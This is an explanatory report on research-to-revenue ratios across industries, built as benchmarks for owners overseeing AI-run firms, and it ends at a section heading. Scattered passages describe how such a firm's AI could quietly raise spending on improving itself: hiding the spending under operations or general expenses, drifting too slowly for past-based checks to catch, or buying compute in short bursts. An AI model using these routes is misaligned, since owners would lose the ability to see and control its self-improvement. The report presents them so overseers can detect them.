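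No version of the budget share can substitute for the self-improvement share. The research heading in a defense budget pays mostly for weapons and other equipment, so a 25% share could consist entirely of missile development. A command could also improve its own AI with money from outside the research heading. For example, if it used operation and maintenance funds to rent computers for its logistics, then used half their capacity to train a better version of its planning system, its research share would not change.

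## Why do some industries spend more of their revenue on research than others?

A profit-maximizing company spends a larger share of its revenue on research if it earns more on each extra sale and if research brings in more extra sales. In the standard model, that share equals the profit margin multiplied by the percentage by which sales volume rises when research spending rises by 1%. Dorfman and Steiner (1954) derived this rule for advertising in *Optimal advertising and optimal quality*, and Needham (1975) applied it to research in *Market Structure and Firms' R & D Behavior*.

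### The profit-maximizing ratio

Take a firm with one product. P is the price, c is the cost of making one more unit, and R is research spending. Q(P, R) is the number of units the firm sells, which depends on both price and research because a better product attracts more buyers at the same price. The firm's profit is

(P − c) Q(P, R) − R.

One more dollar of research sells ∂Q/∂R more units, and each of them brings in P − c. The firm should keep raising R as long as those sales bring in more than the dollar they cost, and stop when

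(P − c) ∂Q/∂R = 1.

Multiplying both sides by R and dividing by revenue, PQ, gives

[(P − c)/P] × [(∂Q/∂R)(R/Q)] = R/(PQ).

The right-hand side is research intensity. The first bracket is the profit margin, m. The second is the percentage rise in sales volume from a 1% rise in research, which economists call an elasticity and which is written here as ε. So the best research intensity is mε. (This assumes that returns to research diminish, so that each further dollar sells fewer extra units than the one before. Otherwise the firm would never want to stop.)

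With a margin of 60% and a response of 0.3, the best ratio is 18%. To check this, suppose the firm has revenue of $1 billion and spends $180 million on research. Spending another 1% on research costs $1.8 million and raises sales by 0.3%, or $3 million. The margin on those sales is 60%, so the firm gets back $1.8 million. If the margin is 85% and the response is still 0.3, the best ratio rises to 25.5%.

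Large drug companies spent an average of 18.4% of their revenue on research and development from 2008 to 2019, according to *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*. This matches the first case, but it isn't evidence for the model because the inputs are only illustrative.

The formula can also be used to infer the response from an industry's research intensity. Another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so suppose software publishers have a margin of 85%. Their research intensity of 14.6% would then imply a response of about 0.17. If a defense contractor's customers held its margin to 10% and the response were 0.3, the contractor would spend 3% of sales on research, close to the company-funded ratios of Lockheed Martin and RTX. If those customers also reimbursed 40% of the research, each dollar of it would cost the contractor only 60 cents,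 and the best ratio would be 3%/0.6, or 5%.

This flexibility makes the formula less useful as a benchmark. Outsiders can estimate a company's margin from its accounts, but not ε, because accounts don't show what sales would have been with a different research budget. A company with an 80% margin that spends 40% of its revenue on research is maximizing profit if ε is 0.5, but spending too much if ε is 0.2.

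### What the model leaves out

The model has only one period, so research pays off at once, but the wait in drug development is long enough to change the result. Scherer (2004), in *The Pharmaceutical Industry*, discusses an estimate that new drugs, most of them approved in the 1990s, cost $802 million each to develop. Only about half of that was money the companies paid out. The rest was the cost of tying up capital, at 11% a year. At that rate, a dollar of gross profit ten years from now is worth about 35 cents today, so a firm with slow projects would spend a smaller share of its revenue than mε. *Modeling the impact of product quality on dynamic pricing and advertising policies* (Chenavaz, Feichtinger and colleagues, 2020) adds time to the model by generalizing the Dorfman–Steiner condition with optimal control, a method for choosing a sequence of decisions over time.

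The model also assumes that the firm has no rivals. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) therefore treats it as a model of monopoly. Rivalry can push research well above the level that would be best for the firms as a group. Suppose that a firm with a 60% margin gains 0.3% in sales from 1% more research if its rivals keep their research unchanged, but only 0.1% if they all increase it by 1%, because most of the gain comes from taking one another's customers. Each firm, treating its rivals' budgets as given, spends 18% of revenue, although the firms would choose 6% if they could agree on a common budget.

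Something like this may happen in pharmaceuticals. Scherer (2007), in *Markets and Uncertainty in Pharmaceutical Development*, considers firms that compete for monopoly positions by running parallel projects until hardly any profit is left. That would explain why drug companies have high gross margins but returns on investment only slightly above normal. A government study cited in Scherer's 2004 article treated research as an investment and estimated that drug companies' returns in the 1980s were two to three percentage points above a normal return of about 10%. The margin in the formula is therefore a poor guide to how much owners earn.

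Uncertainty affects a firm's later ratio of research spending to revenue more than it affects the decision to spend, because a firm can only act on the response it expects. According to Scherer, only 21% to 23% of the new drugs that companies test on people win approval, and Grabowski and Vernon (2000) found in *The determinants of pharmaceutical research* that a few blockbusters dominate the returns. Two firms with the same expectations and research budget can therefore end up with very different ratios if one of them finds a blockbuster and its revenue jumps.

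The basic version also assumes that research only improves the product, but much semiconductor research aims to lower the unit cost of chips, c. This adds a second term to the best ratio, equal to unit cost as a share of price multiplied by the percentage fall in unit cost from a 1% rise in research. If unit cost is 40% of price and falls by 0.2%, the extra term is 8 percentage points, and the ratio rises from 18% to 26%. Chip makers could therefore have a high research intensity even if improving their products won them no more customers than it wins drug makers.

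### Evidence on what drives the differences

Economists usually explain differences between industries by technological opportunity, appropriability (a firm's ability to keep the gains from its research), and demand. Barge-Gil and López (2012) describe these in *R&D Determinants* as additions to older theories about firm size and market power. Technological opportunity is how much improvement a dollar of research buys, and it affects research intensity through ε. Appropriability affects both numbers, since a competitor that copies a product takes some of the sales and forces down the price.

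A company's industry matters far more to its research intensity than its size does. Cohen, Levin and Mowery (1987), in *Firm Size and R&D Intensity*, studied business units of American manufacturers and found that industry explained nearly half of the variance in research intensity, while the sizes of the unit and its parent firm together explained less than 1%. Small companies in the US business survey do have more than double the research intensity of larger ones, but that comparison doesn't hold industry constant, and small companies that do research may be concentrated in research-heavy fields. For a benchmark, matching the industry is therefore much more important than matching firm size.

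It is harder to say which features of an industry explain the difference, because technological opportunity has no obvious unit of measurement. In *The Effects of Market Demand, Technological Opportunity, and Research Spillovers*, Jaffe used each firm's patents to locate it among technologies and its sales to locate it among markets. He found that both positions help explain research intensity. A firm's technological position also helped explain how many patents it got for its research. This is consistent with some fields offering more to discover, but a field can also yield many patents because its inventions are easy to patent.

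Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed senior research executives in more than a hundred manufacturing industries about the ability to keep the gains from research. The answers are informed opinions, so they depend on how the executives understood the questions. Scherer reports that drug research managers consistently attach unusual importance to patents in such surveys, because even a slightly different molecule must go through the full set of clinical tests, which makes it expensive for a competitor to work around a drug patent. In the late 1990s, a drug reached the market with about 12 to 13 years of basic patent life left. Once a patent expires, cheap generic copies can take over, and the margin on that drug collapses.

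The effect of demand is less straightforward because market size cancels out of the formula. If twice as many people need a drug and the firm would sell twice as much at every level of research, the best research budget and revenue both double, so their ratio stays the same. A larger market should therefore attract more research without necessarily raising research intensity.

The drug industry provides good evidence that market size attracts research. ITIF's *The Link Between Drug Prices and Research on the Next Generation of Cures* (2019) describes a 2004 study by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, who looked at how new drugs changed as the baby boomers aged. Drug research does not quickly change how many people are 30 or 60, so a link between a drug's potential market and the number of new drugs should reflect the market's effect on research. As the boomers aged, fewer new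 drugs appeared for the conditions of young people and more for those of older people. Antibiotics attract little research even though the medical need is growing, because doctors hold new ones back until others fail, which keeps sales low. ITIF cites a news report that only three companies were still running clinical research on them.

Research intensity depends on how sensitive buyers are to price. If a firm is free to set its price, its most profitable margin is 1/η, where η is the percentage by which sales volume falls when the price rises by 1%. The best research intensity is then ε/η, so firms with less price-sensitive customers should spend a larger share of revenue on research. Insurance makes patients less sensitive to drug prices. According to Scherer, it paid for about 30% of US prescription drug purchases in 1980 and 68% in 2000.

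Taken literally, however, this version of the formula can give implausible results. *Pharmaceutical regulation in Europe and its impact on corporate R&D* cites a meta-analysis that puts η for drugs at 0.209. With ε at 0.3, the best research intensity would be 144% of revenue. A firm facing such insensitive buyers would keep raising its price until they did react, but real drug prices depend partly on regulation and bargaining with insurers. The original version, mε, still works because it holds at any given price, whoever sets it.

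The effect of profits on research is easiest to see when margins change. The best-known work on this is *The Link Between Gross Profitability And Pharmaceutical R&D Spending* (Scherer, 2001). Scherer's later article says that research spending tends to rise above its trend when the gap between drug revenues and production costs widens, and to fall when the gap narrows. Expected profits drive research spending, and Scherer calls it a fallacy that high research costs force drug companies to charge high prices, as the companies often argue. A firm has already spent the research money by the time it sets a price, so it will charge whatever earns the most from then on.

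In this model, price controls reduce research by a larger percentage than revenue. If a regulator cuts the price of the drug with the 60% margin by a tenth, the margin falls to 55.6% and the best ratio of research to revenue falls from 18% to 16.7%. The US Department of Commerce estimated in 2004, according to ITIF, that price controls in other rich countries cost drug companies $18 billion to $27 billion in revenue a year and reduced research by $5 billion to $8 billion. That is nearly 30 cents of research for each dollar of lost revenue, well above the 18 cents or so per dollar of revenue that these companies spent on average. This agrees with the model, but it also relies on an estimate of what would happen without the controls.

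A competing explanation for the link between profits and research is that profitable companies have cash to spend. Outside investors know less about a drug project than the company does, so they demand a higher return for the risk. A firm that can pay for research from its own earnings will therefore find more projects worthwhile. Grabowski and Vernon studied 11 drug firms from 1974 to 1994 and found that both expected returns and cash flow raised research spending. The formula omits cash flow, so a firm whose cash comes from an old product might spend more than mε predicts, or its managers might just be spending the cash they have.

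None of this explains why one firm in an industry spends more than another. Pakes (1979), in *Aggregation Effects and Panel Data Estimation Problems*, tried to explain why the factors behind differences between industries are so unlike those behind differences within them. Pakes and Schankerman (1980), in *An Exploration into the Determinants of Research Intensity*, published as a book chapter in 1984, then broke down the variation within industries by source. Demand accounted for very little of it. Most of the real variation came from a parameter specific to each firm, which in their theory reflects how well the firm produces knowledge and how much of the benefit it can keep. Errors in the data, especially in measured research, were also important.

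The field has made slow progress. Evans, commenting on Cohen's *Fifty Years of Empirical Studies of Innovative Activity and Performance* (2010), notes that the survey finds few robust results in hundreds of studies and ends with a call for better data. The model is a sensible way to organize the causes, but nobody can use it to calculate what a given industry should spend.

### When research becomes more productive

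AI could make research much more productive. Whether the model predicts that this would raise research intensity depends on what "more productive" means.

Suppose AI lets firms get as much research from one dollar as they now get from two, at any level of spending, and ε stays at 0.3. The firm in the 60% case would raise its research budget by about 35%. Its sales would eventually rise by 35% too, so its best ratio of research to sales would still be 18%. But the firm pays for the research before the new products reach the market, so its ratio would be about 24% until sales caught up, which could take a drug company a decade.

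AI could also raise ε by slowing the rate at which returns to research diminish. A drug maker that used to run out of promising compounds might now have many more, so that its last $10 million of research is worth nearly as much as its first. If ε rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the best ratio rises from 18% to 24% and stays there. Lower production costs have a similar effect. If AI cut unit cost from 40% of the price to 30%, and the price and ε stayed the same, the margin would be 70% and the best ratio would rise from 18% to 21%.

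| Change at a firm with a 60% margin and a response of 0.3 | Margin | Response | Best ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.3 | 18% |
| Every research dollar does twice as much | 60% | 0.3 | 18%, after about 24% while sales catch up |
| Returns to research diminish more slowly | 60% | 0.4 | 24% |
| Unit cost falls by a quarter | 70% | 0.3 | 21% |

In the last three cases, a profit-seeking owner would want the firm to spend more than 18%, at least for a while. An outsider who used the old 18% as the benchmark would suspect drift even though the firm was doing what its owner wanted.

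Research spending by drug companies has broadly followed expected returns. Grabowski and Vernon measured research productivity as sales of new drugs divided by earlier research spending. Productivity fell quickly from 1962 to 1975, after a new law required companies to prove that their drugs worked, and research spending suffered. Between 1974 and 1994, productivity rose by more than half, and companies responded to better expected returns by spending more on research.

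The same reasoning applies to an AI-run firm's spending on its own AI, if that work also raises sales. The drug firm described earlier spends 17% of its revenue on drug research and 3% on improving the AI that runs it. At a margin of 60%, the 3% is right for the owner if 1% more work on the AI raises sales by 0.05%. Tripling the share to 9% is right if 1% more work now raises sales by 0.15%. But if the response of sales to drug research has not changed, the owner would still want to spend 17% of revenue on drugs, and total research intensity should rise to 26%. A firm that instead cut drug research to 11% to hold the total at 20% would need a further justification, such as AI that spots failing drugs before the expensive trials begin. Its overseers could ask for evidence, such as a comparison of the AI's predictions with the results of trials that went ahead.

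## How steady are the ratios over time, and how far do firms differ within one industry?

A large company's research intensity typically varies by about five percentage points around its own long-run average. Companies in the same industry differ by more than that, and the differences tend to last. A company's past ratios therefore predict its current ratio better than the industry average does, although a sharp change in sales can shift the ratio substantially in a single year.

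### The record since 2000

Coad (2017), in *Persistent heterogeneity of R&D intensities within sectors*, followed several thousand of the world's largest research spenders from 2000 to 2015, using the accounts behind the European Commission's Scoreboard. For four industries, Coad plotted the ratios of the ten companies with the largest sales.

The big drug companies' ratios were steady apart from a brief jump at Sanofi in 2003, and the differences between them were about as wide in 2015 as in 2000. AstraZeneca's ratio stayed near 16% and Bayer's near 8%, though part of that gap may come from Bayer's other businesses, such as farm chemicals. Semiconductor companies' ratios fluctuated sharply between 2000 and 2003, then settled into lasting differences. Software companies' ratios moved slightly closer together, while those of industrial machinery makers moved further apart.

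Averages for the drug industry also look steady. Large drug companies spent 18.4% of revenue on research from 2008 to 2019, and the US business survey gives 17.8% for 2023. The two figures cover different companies, so they can't establish a trend.

Total research spending has grown fastest in software. The sector's share of the world's business research rose from 13% in 2015 to 25% in 2024, according to Science|Business. Nindl, Napolitano and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 EU Industrial R&D Investment Scoreboard*, calculate that software companies contributed 27% to 49% of the worldwide increase each year from 2013 to 2022, but only 14.7% in 2023. Software companies' sales grew too, so their research intensity may not have risen. The European Commission's public database, which covers 2011 to 2024, could be used to calculate that intensity directly.

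### Why companies change research spending slowly

Most research money pays for people, and much of what they know is not written down. A chemist who has spent five years on a family of compounds knows which experiments failed and why. If the company lays off the chemist in a bad year, it loses that knowledge, perhaps to a competitor, and must later find and train a replacement. Economists call these adjustment costs.

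Suppose a company in a sales slump could save $36 million a year by dismissing 100 researchers, at the US company average of $360,000 per research worker. Recruiting and training replacements later would cost $20 million, and project delays would cost another $20 million. The dismissals would save money only if the slump lasted longer than about 13 months. A company that expects sales to recover within a year should keep its researchers, even if it has to draw down its savings to pay them.

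Brown and Petersen (2011), in *Cash holdings and R&D smoothing*, tested whether companies use cash reserves to keep their research spending steady. Young companies often pay for research by selling new shares, and the market for new shares boomed and then collapsed between 1998 and 2002. Brown and Petersen estimate that young firms used their cash to reduce the resulting swings in research spending by about 75%. Companies with easier access to finance also seem to have kept their research steady, without needing large cash reserves. The 75% figure relies on a statistical model of what young firms would have spent on research without the cash, which can't be observed directly.

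Brown and Petersen, in *Which Investments Do Firms Protect?*, found that during the financial crisis that began in 2007, companies with research programs typically cut spending on buildings and equipment far more than spending on research. They used cash to protect research but not fixed investment, and some appear to have let their stock of equipment shrink to keep research stable.

Research budgets do change, however. In Coad's data, the median company raised its research spending by about 7% a year, but a few companies made drastic changes often enough that the average change poorly describes what most companies did.

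### When the ratio moves because sales did

A company's research intensity changes with its sales, even when its research spending is constant. If sales fall by a quarter and the research budget stays the same, research intensity rises by a third.

Many managers describe setting research budgets as a fixed percentage of sales. If a company followed this rule exactly, its ratio would stay constant and its research budget would rise and fall in proportion to sales. Coad quotes Ralph Gomory, a former senior vice-president of IBM, as saying that research "is often a fixed percent of sales", though Gomory admitted to exaggerating. Philips, the electronics company, has said that financial analysts watch this percentage at research-intensive companies, which gives managers another reason to keep it stable.

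A simple model covers both habits and everything in between. Let R be research spending, S sales, and τ the ratio the company aims for. Each year the company closes a fraction λ of the gap between last year's spending and its target:

Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ + λ(τSₜ − Rₜ₋₁).

The company keeps its ratio fixed if λ = 1 and its spending fixed if λ = 0. The table shows a company with a target ratio of 20% and λ = 0.3, first in a slump in which sales fall by a quarter and then in a boom in which they double.

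| Year | Slump: sales | Research | Ratio | Boom: sales | Research | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1,000 million | $200 million | 20.0% | $1,000 million | $200 million | 20.0% |
| First | $750 million | $185 million | 24.7% | $2,000 million | $260 million | 13.0% |
| Second | $750 million | $175 million | 23.3% | $2,000 million | $302 million | 15.1% |
| Third | $750 million | $167 million | 22.3% | $2,000 million | $331 million | 16.6% |

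The company keeps the same target throughout, but its ratio jumps in the slump while it is cutting research and falls by seven points during the boom in a year when research spending rises by 30%.

Changes in sales moved the ratio of research spending to sales at two American chip companies. Nvidia's ratio fell even though it was spending more on research, because its sales of AI chips grew much faster. Intel's ratio rose in the early 2020s mainly because its sales shrank.

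The same thing happens to whole sectors. *2023 R&D To Sales Ratios by Industry Sector* (2024), a summary of data on more than 2,800 companies, gives growth in both research and sales, and the previous year's ratio follows from these if the growth rates cover the same companies:

| Sector | Growth in research, 2023 | Growth in sales, 2023 | Implied ratio, 2022 | Ratio, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
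| Manufacturing | 10.7% | −0.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Services | 11.4% | 11.6% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | −16.7% | 76.6% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| All sectors | 10.7% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

Manufacturers and service companies (a category that probably includes software) increased research spending at nearly the same rate, but only the manufacturers' ratio rose, because their sales were flat. The ratio in finance fell by more than half, and about three quarters of that fall came from higher sales. Sales in finance rose 77%, which probably reflects growth at a few companies or a change in which companies the data include.

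When a company's research intensity changes unusually, the first step is to find out how much of the change came from research spending and how much from sales. If both changes are small, the percentage change in the ratio is roughly the percentage change in research spending minus the percentage change in sales. For an AI-run organization, the change in research spending is more informative because managers decide on it directly, while sales also depend on customers and competitors.

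### The spread within an industry

Most companies in a typical industry have fairly low ratios, and a few have very high ones. Cohen and Klepper (1992), in *The Anatomy of Industry R&D Intensity Distributions*, examined this pattern in American manufacturing, using data on each firm's separate lines of business. They found similar patterns across industries and proposed that chance could produce them. In their model, chance affects an unobserved factor that determines how much research a firm does, and the firm's size affects how much it earns from that research.

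A small calculation shows how chance can have this effect. Suppose an industry offers 20 possible lines of research, each costing 1% of sales, and each firm has a 10% chance of having the expertise for each line. Firms will spend an average of 2% of sales on research, but about 12% of firms will spend nothing, two thirds will spend 2% or less, and about 4% will spend 5% or more. These differences arise even though the firms' owners have the same goals, the firms face the same market, and none of them is making a mistake.

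If the chance of having the expertise is 50% instead, the average ratio rises to 10%, but the typical distance from it rises only from 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points. The spread therefore falls from 67% to 22% of the average. Cohen and Klepper's model likewise links an industry's average ratio to its relative spread, without assuming that either causes the other.

Lee (2002), in *Industry R&D intensity distributions*, extended this work to seven industries in six countries and attributed the shape of the distributions to differences in firms' technological competence. The two explanations are compatible, because early luck could give a firm lasting competence. Pakes and Schankerman add that firms in the same industry differ much more in research intensity than in their use of traditional inputs.

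In Coad's data for 2015, the standard deviation of companies' ratios around their industry's average, a measure of the typical distance from it, was about 10 percentage points. Among the 535 companies that stayed in the data throughout, it was just under 6. These figures pool all industries, and the spread is probably wider where companies do a lot of research, so a drug company could be 10 points from its industry's average without being unusual.

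Coad found that sorting companies into 82 industries explains 26% of the variance in their R&D intensity, and sorting them into 119 narrower ones explains 32%. Cohen, Levin and Mowery found that industry explains nearly half, but they studied business units, which fit into a single industry more neatly than whole companies do. For an AI-run conglomerate, a separate benchmark for each business should work better than one for the whole group.

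In Coad's data, company sales alone explain 27% of the variance, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that size explains less than 1%. Coad suspects the difference arises partly because the Scoreboard selects companies that spend a lot on research. A very large company can qualify with a ratio of 1%, but a small one needs a high ratio, so the small companies in the data look unusually research-intensive.

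### Which average to use

Because the distribution has a long upper tail, different averages of the same companies give very different answers. A weighted average divides total research by total sales. A simple average gives every company's ratio the same weight, and the median is the ratio of the company in the middle. Take an invented drug industry with five companies:

| Company | Sales | Research | Ratio |
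|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $9 billion | 15% |
| B | $30 billion | $6 billion | 20% |
| C | $8 billion | $0.8 billion | 10% |
| D | $1.5 billion | $0.45 billion | 30% |
| E | $0.5 billion | $0.4 billion | 80% |

The weighted average is 16.7%, the median 20% and the simple average 31%. Company D's 30% is nearly twice the weighted average but slightly below the simple average. Someone could therefore make its spending look excessive or normal by choosing which of these accurate averages to compare it with.

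The differences are just as large in real data. Across all industries in Coad's sample, the simple average is 8.9% and the median is 4.2%. Dividing average research spending (€172 million) by average sales (€5.26 billion) gives a weighted average of about 3.3%. A minority of companies with very high ratios pull the simple average up to more than double the median.

A different weakness of the weighted average is that a few giants can determine it. According to Nindl and colleagues, the 50 largest spenders did 40% of the research by the Scoreboard's 2,000 companies in 2023, and the ten largest did 18%. If one giant's sales rose sharply, an industry's weighted average could fall even if every other company's ratio stayed the same, while the median would barely move.

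The median is usually the best of the three for judging one organization, especially alongside the range covering the middle half of companies. Official US figures are weighted averages, which are better suited to questions about an industry's total spending than about a typical firm.

### Companies with little or no revenue

Research intensity is not a useful measure for a company with little or no revenue. A young biotechnology company may spend ten years developing its first drug, funded by investors. If it spends $40 million on research and its only revenue is a $2 million grant, its ratio is 2,000%. If it has no revenue, the ratio is undefined.

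NCSES's *Domestic sales and domestic R&D performed by the company as a percentage* covers US companies with one to nine employees that did research in 2023. As a group, those specializing in biotechnology research spent 94% of their sales on research, and those among them with one to four employees spent 105%. Software publishers with one to nine employees spent 35%, compared with 14.6% for software publishers in the main survey. Drug manufacturers of that size spent 30% and semiconductor manufacturers 38%, also well above the figures for larger firms, but both estimates have very large sampling errors.

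Even these figures are weighted averages, in which companies with sales offset those without. A group's ratio could be 94% because every company spends 94% of its sales on R&D, or because half spend 40% and the rest have hardly any revenue.

Researchers often leave out extreme cases. Coad drops companies that have no sales or spend more than 100% of their sales on research, then checks whether other cutoffs change the results. This is sensible for studying established companies, but it removes the upper end of the distribution. An overseer who compared a start-up with the remaining companies would conclude that it was abnormal only because similar companies had been excluded.

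The median works better than the simple average when a company has no sales. Suppose a sixth company with $350 million of research and no sales joins the invented industry above. The simple average becomes undefined, because the new company's ratio requires dividing by zero. The weighted average rises slightly, to 17%. If the new company counts as having the highest ratio, the median rises from 20% to 25%.

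For the company itself, dividing research by total costs is more informative than dividing it by revenue. If the biotechnology company spends $40 million on research and $10 million on everything else, research is 80% of its costs. If it then received $100 million for licensing its drug to a larger company, its research intensity would fall from 2,000% to 39%, but research would still be 80% of its costs. Dividing by revenue would pose the same problem for an AI-run start-up, while research's share of its costs would at least respond to its own decisions.

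### Companies that report no research

Some companies have sales but publish no research figure, and this blank does not always mean zero. Koh and Reeb (2015), in *Missing R&D*, compared companies' accounts with patent records and found that many of these companies do research. Of the companies that left research out of their accounts, 10.5% applied for and received patents. That was 14 times the rate among companies that explicitly reported zero, which implies that less than 1% of those companies did so.

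*Innovation disclosure in times of uncertainty*, citing Koh and Reeb, reports that around half of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange give no figure for R&D spending, not even a zero. The paper lists several possible reasons: a company may be unable to separate research from its general expenses, may consider the amount too small to matter, or may be careless because the reporting rules are weakly enforced.

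Koh and Reeb have evidence that reporting practice is partly responsible. Companies that had patents but reported no research spending became more likely to report some after they were forced to change auditors. A new auditor should have no immediate effect on how much research a company does, so at least some of these companies had probably been doing research before they reported it.

Companies that report no research may still do a substantial amount of it. *Mismeasuring innovation around the world*, which covers 29 countries, finds that companies with patents but no reported research average 23.7 patents a year, against 25.7 for companies that report research. The comparison makes the non-reporting companies look more inventive than they are as a group, because it includes only those with patents. Patents are also an incomplete measure, because a software company may keep its best work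 secret.

*Deleting Unreported Innovation* (Koh, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) tested six ways of handling companies that don't report their R&D spending. It found that leaving these companies out, or counting their spending as zero and flagging them, can bias the results. The paper recommends multiple imputation, in which a researcher fills each gap several times with plausible values based on similar companies and then combines the results. This can improve an industry benchmark, but it can't show what a particular company spent.

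If the managers of an AI-run organization recorded work on the organization's own AI under general expenses, its accounts might show little or no research, and a test based on research intensity would not detect the problem. A missing figure, or one that disappears after several years of regular reporting, is a reason to ask for the underlying records.

### A company's own past against its industry's average

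Coad's figures allow a rough comparison of a company's own average and its industry as benchmarks for its R&D ratio. The yearly ratios have a standard deviation of 12.9 percentage points overall and 5.3 points around each company's own average. Squaring the ratio of these two figures shows that changes within companies over time account for only about 17% of the variance. Companies' own averages account for the other 83%, while the 119 industry categories account for 32%.

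Part of that advantage is automatic, because 4,627 company averages will fit any data better than 119 industry averages, but adjusting for this lowers the figure only to about 81%. The true advantage is somewhat smaller, because each company's average also includes its later years, which a forecaster would not have. Even so, a benchmark based on the company's own record would typically be off by 5 or 6 points, compared with nearly 11 for one based on its industry.

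For 15 years, a benchmark of 12%, halfway between the R&D intensities of AstraZeneca and Bayer, would have been about four points too low for AstraZeneca and four points too high for Bayer.

Coad found that companies below their industry's average tend to raise their ratios faster than those above it, but the effect is too small to make the average much more useful. A company five percentage points below the average raises its ratio about 4% faster per year than one at the average. For example, if the average stays at 15%, a company at 10% would rise to about 10.4% in a year, closing less than a tenth of the gap.

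The spread within industries did not shrink either. Among the 535 companies with a full record, the standard deviation around the industry average rose from 4.9 points in 2000 to 5.7 in 2015. This is compatible with the movement toward the average, because while a company whose ratio jumps after a bad year for sales will usually come back down, other companies' ratios jump in the meantime for the same reason.

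Cattaruzzo partly disagrees, and finds convergence within industries using a newer statistical method. But the method tests for a weak form of convergence, which it could find even if companies' R&D intensities remain far apart.

*Persistence of R&D intensities in the world's top investors in R&D* (Pigini, Sterlacchini and Valentini, 2025) concludes that after a disturbance, companies return toward their own target ratio rather than their industry's average. The study covers large research spenders in pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, software, and two kinds of hardware. Its method separates the direct effect of last year's ratio on this year's from permanent differences between companies.

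Pigini and colleagues found that, in the most research-intensive industries, companies that keep high ratios for years tend to be younger ones with low profits that are trying to catch up with older companies. Owners would approve of that reason, so a persistently high ratio is not by itself a sign of trouble. An earlier version of the paper, Pigini and colleagues (2023), found that companies with low ratios are more likely than those with high ratios to move toward the middle of their industry, so an unusually high ratio is more likely to last than an unusually low one.

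A company's own past can be a misleading benchmark when drift is slow, because the drift becomes part of that past. Suppose an AI-run firm raises its spending on its own AI by one percentage point of revenue a year, from 3% to 13% over a decade, while other research stays at 17%. Research intensity rises from 20% to 30%, but it is never more than one point higher than the year before, which is far less than the ordinary variation. Owners should also compare later years with a fixed record from before the AI systems took over most decisions.

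### When research runs on rented compute

Research spending changes slowly mainly because researchers are costly to replace, and this matters less when AI agents do the research. A company that dismisses a chemist loses what the chemist learned. If it runs AI agents on chips rented by the hour, it can stop today and start again next month with what the agents learned still stored in its models and records.

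Brown and Petersen's evidence from the crisis supports the same conclusion, although it does not concern compute. Companies protected their research staff and cut equipment. Compute is more like equipment than staff, so managers would probably cut it sooner than staff.

How a fall in revenue affects research intensity depends on the compute rental contract. Take two firms that each have $500 million in revenue and spend $100 million on research. One spends $80 million on staff and $20 million on compute, and the other does the reverse. Revenue then falls by a quarter, to $375 million, and both firms cut research staff by 10%.

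| After revenue falls by a quarter | Staff | Compute | Research intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly staff, flexible compute | $72 million | $15 million | 23.2% |
| Mostly compute, flexible contract | $18 million | $60 million | 20.8% |
| Mostly compute, fixed contract | $18 million | $80 million | 26.1% |

If the compute-heavy firm can cut its chip rentals in line with revenue, its R&D spending varies more but its ratio of R&D to revenue is steadier. If it has committed to pay for the chips whether it uses them or not, its ratio rises more than the staff-heavy firm's when revenue falls. Owning the chips has a similar effect, since they depreciate even when idle. R&D spending should therefore still adjust slowly to revenue wherever firms commit to compute for years ahead.

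R&D spending can rise much faster when the money goes to compute instead of staff. The drug firm in the earlier example tripled spending on its own AI, from $30 million to $90 million. Spending the extra $60 million on staff would have meant hiring about 170 people, at the average cost per research worker. Advertising the jobs and interviewing candidates would have taken months, and many people would have noticed. The firm's AI systems could buy $60 million of compute in a single order, if a supplier had the capacity.

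Annual accounts can also hide short bursts of spending. The firm's usual $30 million a year is $2.5 million a month. If it spent $20 million in one month and the usual amount in the other eleven, the annual total would be $47.5 million. On revenue of $1 billion, research intensity would rise from 20% to 21.75%. That is well within the normal variation for a large company, but a monthly record of compute use would show an eightfold jump.

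## What do AI companies themselves spend?

Anthropic spent roughly 40% of its revenue on computing for research in the first half of 2026, not counting researchers' pay. American chip makers, by comparison, spend 25.8% of their sales on all research. Anthropic's figure for 2025 was about 90%, and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent several times their revenue.

At an AI company, research intensity and the self-improvement share are nearly equal because the product is the AI that the researchers are improving. The owners have also agreed to this spending. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, and notes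 that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A drug maker has no such purpose, which is one reason to be careful about judging its research spending against that of AI companies.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus containing its accounts. Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26, 2026, and added third-quarter results a week later. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) call the prospectus the first largely audited look at the finances of a leading AI company, although the 2026 results are unaudited.

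Compute and infrastructure is Anthropic's largest operating expense. It came to 55% of the company's $16.286 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent twice its revenue on compute. The ratio rose to 58% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), from the Chinese business news site TMTPost.

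| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | 201% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | About $2.0 billion | About $3.0 billion | About 147% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | 71% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

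The second-quarter figures come from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), and the first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus those. The row for late 2025 is less exact. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives two figures, 67 and 69 cents, for the revenue Anthropic collected per dollar of compute in that quarter. The quarter's revenue is the year's $4.6 billion minus the revenue from the first nine months.

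### How much of the compute goes to research?

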